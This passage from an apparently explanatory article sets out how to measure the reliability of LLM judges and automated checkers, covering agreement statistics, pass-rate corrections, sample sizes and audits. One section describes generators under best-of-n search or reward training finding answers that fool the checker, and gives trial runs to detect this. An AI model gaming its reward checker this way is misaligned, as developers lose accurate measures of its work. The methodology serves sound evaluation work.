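| Claim by claim, entailment model | Gemma 3 12B | −0.96 | −0.82 |
| Claim by claim, RAGAS | GPT-4o-mini | −0.95 | −0.87 |
| Claim by claim, entailment model | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.94 | −0.83 |
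| Judge | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.86 | −0.74 |
| Judge | Phi-4 14B | −0.81 | −0.74 |
| Judge | Gemma 3 4B | −0.79 | −0.63 |
| Judge | Mistral Small 3.1 24B | −0.76 | −0.71 |
| Judge | Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.72 | −0.63 |
| Judge | Prometheus 2 7B | −0.70 | −0.62 |

All three claim-by-claim methods did better than every judge. Llama 3.3 70B is the fairest comparison because it appears in both groups, and it improved from −0.86 to −0.94 when it only had to split the text into claims. Prometheus, which its developers had tuned for grading, came last.

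The design favours methods that count facts, because the levels differ in how many facts are wrong. A judge that gives a very low score after one serious error would have a weaker Pearson correlation, but might be better for pass-or-fail verdicts. Gharsallah and colleagues also acknowledge that some changes leave the core of a long answer intact.

A method can also have a good correlation and still fail on the smallest change. Five versions of an answer form ten pairs, so a method that ordered nine pairs correctly but ordered A0 and A1 at random would still average a Kendall value of −0.9 per question. A developer who needs a pass-or-fail checker should therefore test it only on A0 and A1, and count a question as passed only if the checker accepts A0 and rejects A1. A checker that accepts everything then scores 0%, instead of the 50% it would get if each answer were marked separately.

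### Swapped references and stronger generators

On the swapped-reference test, a checker meant to apply an answer key should follow the false reference, while one meant to check facts should contradict it or report the conflict. Each false reference again needs two candidate answers, one that is true and one that matches the reference.

For the fifth test, the developer collects answers to the same questions from several generators of increasing strength, including the strongest available, and measures the false acceptance rate for each. Weak generators more often contradict themselves or make other obvious errors. A verifier that relies on these errors accepts more of the wrong answers from stronger generators, where such errors are rarer. Zhou and colleagues found that their verifiers accepted nearly all correct answers from strong generators, so the true acceptance rate would not reveal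 this problem.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) had three leading models check the steps of their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems, and human annotators labelled every step. Each model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. This is only modestly encouraging, because a model that accepted all its own steps would get the same share right in both tasks. The models caught some of their own errors, but they may still have missed many.

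### Answers selected or trained to pass

The last test most closely matches how people use checkers as filters and rewards. The developer has a generator write 1, 10, 100 and then 1,000 answers to each question, keeps the answer from each set that the checker scores highest, and has people label it as correct or incorrect. If the share of correct answers starts to fall as the number of attempts grows, the search is finding answers that fool the checker. The developer should then limit the number of attempts.

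A checker that will supply rewards needs a trial training run as well. Throughout the run, people or a more reliable checker that plays no part in the reward grade samples of the generator's answers. If the reward rises while the grades fall, the generator has found a weakness in the checker. After fixing it, the developer has to repeat the search for weaknesses from the beginning. A pass doesn't rule out weaknesses that a stronger generator or a longer search might find.

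### Why percentage agreement misleads

Many studies summarise a checker's performance as the percentage of its verdicts that agree with people's. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are correct, and the checker accepts 891 of these and 80 of the 100 wrong ones. It agrees with people on 91.1% of the answers even though it accepts most of the wrong ones.

Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, recommend reporting Scott's π as well, which corrects for agreement by chance:

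π = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if both accepted answers at random, at the average of the checker's and the people's acceptance rates. In the example, that average is 93.55%, so chance agreement is 87.9% and π is only 0.26. Cohen's kappa uses the same formula but calculates chance agreement from each grader's own acceptance rate. This treats part of a lenient checker's bias as chance, so kappa is slightly higher here, at 0.28.

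Thakur and colleagues tested judges on an easy task, one where people hardly disagree. Eleven language models and two word-matching rules used reference answers to grade nine generators' answers to 400 trivia questions. Human graders agreed with their own majority 98.5% of the time, with a Scott's π (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.96. The best judges reached a π of about 0.88.

Llama 3 8B agreed with people on well over 80% of the answers, but its Scott's π was only about 0.6. It marked 82.75% of answers from Llama 2 13B's chat version correct and 81.75% of Mistral 7B's, while people marked 56.5% and 71.75% correct, so it ranked the two models in the wrong order. Even a high π doesn't guarantee an accurate score. Thakur and colleagues report that the best judges' scores differed from people's by up to 5 points, but their full results include larger gaps, such as the 8.25 points by which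 Llama 3.1 70B overrated the same chat model.

One way to measure leniency is to assume that a judge gives the right verdict with a certain probability and otherwise guesses, with some probability of guessing "correct". For most of the judges tested, this second probability was well above one half. The table converts the fitted values into acceptance rates.

| Judge | Scott's π | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
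|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.88 | 99% | 12% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 96% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 | 96% | 19% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.69 | over 99% | 34% |
| JudgeLM 7B | 0.65 | 74% | 6% |

A single agreement figure can't show which kind of error a checker tends to make. Llama 2 70B and JudgeLM have similar values of π, but one accepts a third of the wrong answers, while the other rejects a quarter of the correct ones.

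A checker with a poor agreement score can still be useful for ranking. A rule that accepted any response containing a reference answer had a π of only 0.64, but its ranking of the nine generators was almost identical to the human one (a rank correlation of 0.99). The rule was too strict with every generator, so their order hardly changed.

Some judges failed even simpler checks. Several sometimes rejected a candidate answer copied word for word from a reference answer. Llama 2 70B also accepted many responses that consisted only of "Yes" or "Sure", perhaps because it graded one of the reference answers instead. Neither check needs human labels, so a developer can run both before any of the six tests.

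Agreement with people is also harder to interpret when they disagree among themselves. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 examples. The test leaves out each annotator in turn and measures whether the model or that person agrees better with the rest. The model passes if it does at least as well as half of the annotators, after an allowance for its lower cost. A pass justifies using the model in place of one of these annotators, but the test can't reveal a mistake that all of them make. The sample is also far too small to show that wrong acceptances are rare.

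### Correcting a measured pass rate

Once a developer knows both acceptance rates, a short formula corrects the share of answers that the checker passes:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the true acceptance rate, and specificity is one minus the false acceptance rate. The formula comes from Rogan and Gladen's 1978 method for using an imperfect screening test to estimate how common a disease is (*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, 2026).

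Suppose a checker with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90 accepts 60% of a generator's answers. It would accept 10% if all the answers were wrong and 95% if all were right. The observed 60% is 50 points into that 85-point range, so the true share of correct answers is (0.60 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.50/0.85, or 58.8%.

The correction is small here because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. This checker would mark 27% of answers correct for a generator that is right 20% of the time, and about 91% for one that is right 95% of the time. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that an imperfect judge in general overestimates the accuracy of weak systems and underestimates that of strong ones. This checker's estimates are too high when the true rate is below 67% and too low when it is above.

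The denominator is the true acceptance rate minus the false acceptance rate, which statisticians call Youden's J. The measured difference between two generators is the true difference multiplied by J, so a 10-point lead looks like 8.5 points when J is 0.85. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends J for choosing between judges because, unlike percentage agreement, it doesn't depend on what share of the test answers are correct.

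*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction in a study of reviews of scientific papers, where a model decided whether pairs of points from different reviewers were similar. On labelled pairs, the model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. It wrongly accepted the other 3 dissimilar pairs, a false acceptance rate of 3.2%. The correction gives a negative result when the observed rate is below this figure, and the study set such results to zero. The paper also states the main assumption, that both error rates are the same across all 65,704 pairs.

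A judge's error rates measured on one generator often don't hold for another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both scores with the same pair of error rates widened that gap to 33 points (95% confidence interval 19 to 49). The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma, with a Youden's J of 0.09, than for Qwen, with 0.38.

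No correction makes up for a judge this poor. Using separate rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Prediction-powered inference, using labelled answers from both models, correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points.

The two correction methods depend on different assumptions. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference is biased if the share of correct answers in the labelled sample differs from that in the full set. The Rogan-Gladen formula still works when the shares differ, but only if the checker accepts correct answers at the same rate in both sets, and wrong answers at the same rate in both. A developer with a fresh random sample from each generator can use either method, though Fiedler found prediction-powered inference more stable.

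### Uncertainty in the two rates

The 58.8% is less precise than it looks. Suppose the checker graded 10,000 answers, but the developer estimated its acceptance rates from only 100 correct and 100 wrong answers. If those rates were known exactly, the 95% margin of error would be about 1 point. A formula from Lee, Zeng and colleagues that includes the uncertainty in both rates gives a margin of about 4 points. Having the checker grade a million more answers would hardly reduce this margin, but labelling 500 answers of each kind would roughly halve it.

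A worse checker makes the estimate less certain because the formula divides by J. With a true acceptance rate of 0.80 and a false acceptance rate of 0.40, the same 200 labels give a margin of about 16 points. If people labelled 200 random answers from the generator without using the checker, the margin would be about 7 points.

The proof by Lee, Zeng and colleagues implies that if a checker is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers, the formula can beat human labels alone only when that accuracy is above about 85%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two responses, was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark. Even a good checker replaces only a limited number of human labels when the generator is as strong as the checker.

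Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, reduce the uncertainty by limiting how bad the judge can plausibly be. They use the labelled sample to calculate a range for the rate at which the judge accepts right answers, and another for the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. If the judge accepted 10 of 100 wrong answers, for example, a 75% range for the false acceptance rate is roughly 7% to 14%. They then look for the true score and the two rates that best explain the human labels and judge verdicts together, keeping each rate within its range.

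The restriction makes the estimate less sensitive to chance, but biases it if the real rate is outside the range. It is usually worthwhile when there are few labels. On two datasets, one of toxic comments and one of unsafe responses, the method cut the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with the standard methods. Treating answers separately according to the judge's confidence raised the reduction to over 30% in the best case. These reductions are useful, but the developer still needs the labels.

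Shen and colleagues also show how to divide the labelling effort between correct and wrong answers. If only 5% of a generator's answers are wrong, a small error in the estimated share of correct answers that the judge rejects distorts the score 19 times as much as an equal error in the estimated share of wrong answers it catches. Most labels should therefore go to correct answers when estimating a strong generator's average score, but to wrong answers when supporting a safety claim.

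### How many wrong answers a safety claim needs

To show that a checker accepts fewer than 1% of wrong answers, a developer can test it on about 300 answers that people know to be wrong. If it accepts none of them, the false acceptance rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. This is because, if the real rate were 1%, the chance of the checker accepting none of n wrong answers would be 0.99 to the power n, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. The method Shen and colleagues use to calculate their ranges gives 298.

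| Claim about the false acceptance rate | Wrong answers needed if the checker accepts none | Wrong answers needed if it accepts one |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | about 60 | about 95 |
| Below 1% | about 300 | about 475 |
| Below 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,750 |

A checker has a good chance of passing only if it accepts wrong answers at a rate well below the claimed limit. One that accepts 0.5% of wrong answers would reject all 300 in the test only 22% of the time. The developer should fix the number of answers in advance and use new ones after any change to the checker, because repeated attempts give a bad checker more chances to pass by luck.

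A test shows how reliable a checker is only for the kinds of answers in the test. In an analysis of one weak generator's mistakes, Thakur and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo accepted about 2% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing, but 66% of those that gave only part of the required answer. A test containing only the first kind of mistake would have missed this weakness. The answers should also come from different questions, because ten versions of the same mistake on each of 30 questions may provide little more evidence than one per question.

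Even a false acceptance rate of 1% can be too high if the generator is rarely correct or can keep trying. If it submits 100 wrong answers, each with an independent 1% chance of acceptance, the checker accepts at least one of them 63% of the time.

### Abstention, audits and retesting

Letting a checker abstain and pass difficult cases to a person helps only if the checker can tell which cases are difficult. Suppose it accepts 525 answers, 50 of them wrong, and then abstains on the 105 it is least sure about. If its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, about 10 of those 105 will be wrong, and precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) will stay at about 90.5%. If 35 of them are wrong, precision will rise to 96.4%. The developer should report how often the checker abstains along with its error rates on the remaining cases, because a checker can look accurate by judging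 only easy cases.

A judge's stated confidence is a weak guide to whether its verdict is right. Xu, Razak and colleagues (2026) found this in *VERA* with two Qwen3 models, and got better results from the models' internal activations. For each possible verdict, they averaged a model's activations over cases where that verdict was known to be right and over cases where it was known to be wrong, then measured which average a new case more closely resembled. This method requires verified verdicts and access to the model's internals, so it isn't available to someone who rents a judge through a commercial service.

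People should also audit a random sample of the answers the checker accepts. This measures precision directly, without estimates of the base rate or of either acceptance rate. If 3% of the accepted answers are wrong, an audit of 100 has about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong answer. The sample has to include answers the checker was confident about, because abstention doesn't catch confident mistakes. The auditors should grade each answer without seeing the verdict. A smaller sample of rejected answers shows whether the checker has become too strict.

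A developer can use the new labels from the audits to improve the checker. Xu and colleagues updated their judges with five batches of human votes, giving more weight to errors and to verdicts that the internal signal marked as unreliable. The larger judge's accuracy on a set of deliberately misleading comparisons rose to 70.2%, compared with 57.1% for a standard way of training on the same votes. Gains on three other benchmarks were 1.6 to 3.2 points, and the updated judges got worse on some safety questions. A checker needs to be tested again after an update.

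A new generator also requires new labels, even if the checker hasn't changed. Fiedler recommends reporting both acceptance rates for each generator and the difference in J between generators, all with confidence intervals. If the interval for that difference excludes zero, the old rates no longer apply. An interval that includes zero is only weak evidence that they still do. On mathematics questions, Fiedler's intervals for Gemma and Qwen included zero, yet a correction with shared rates made Gemma look clearly worse than Qwen when the two were nearly equal.

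Small samples usually reveal only large changes in a checker's false acceptance rate. A developer who tests the checker on 100 wrong answers from the old generator and 100 from the new one would usually notice a rise from 10% to 25%, but would usually miss a rise from 10% to 15%. If 20% of the generator's answers are correct and the checker accepts 95% of those, the rise to 15% would lower precision from 70% to 61%.
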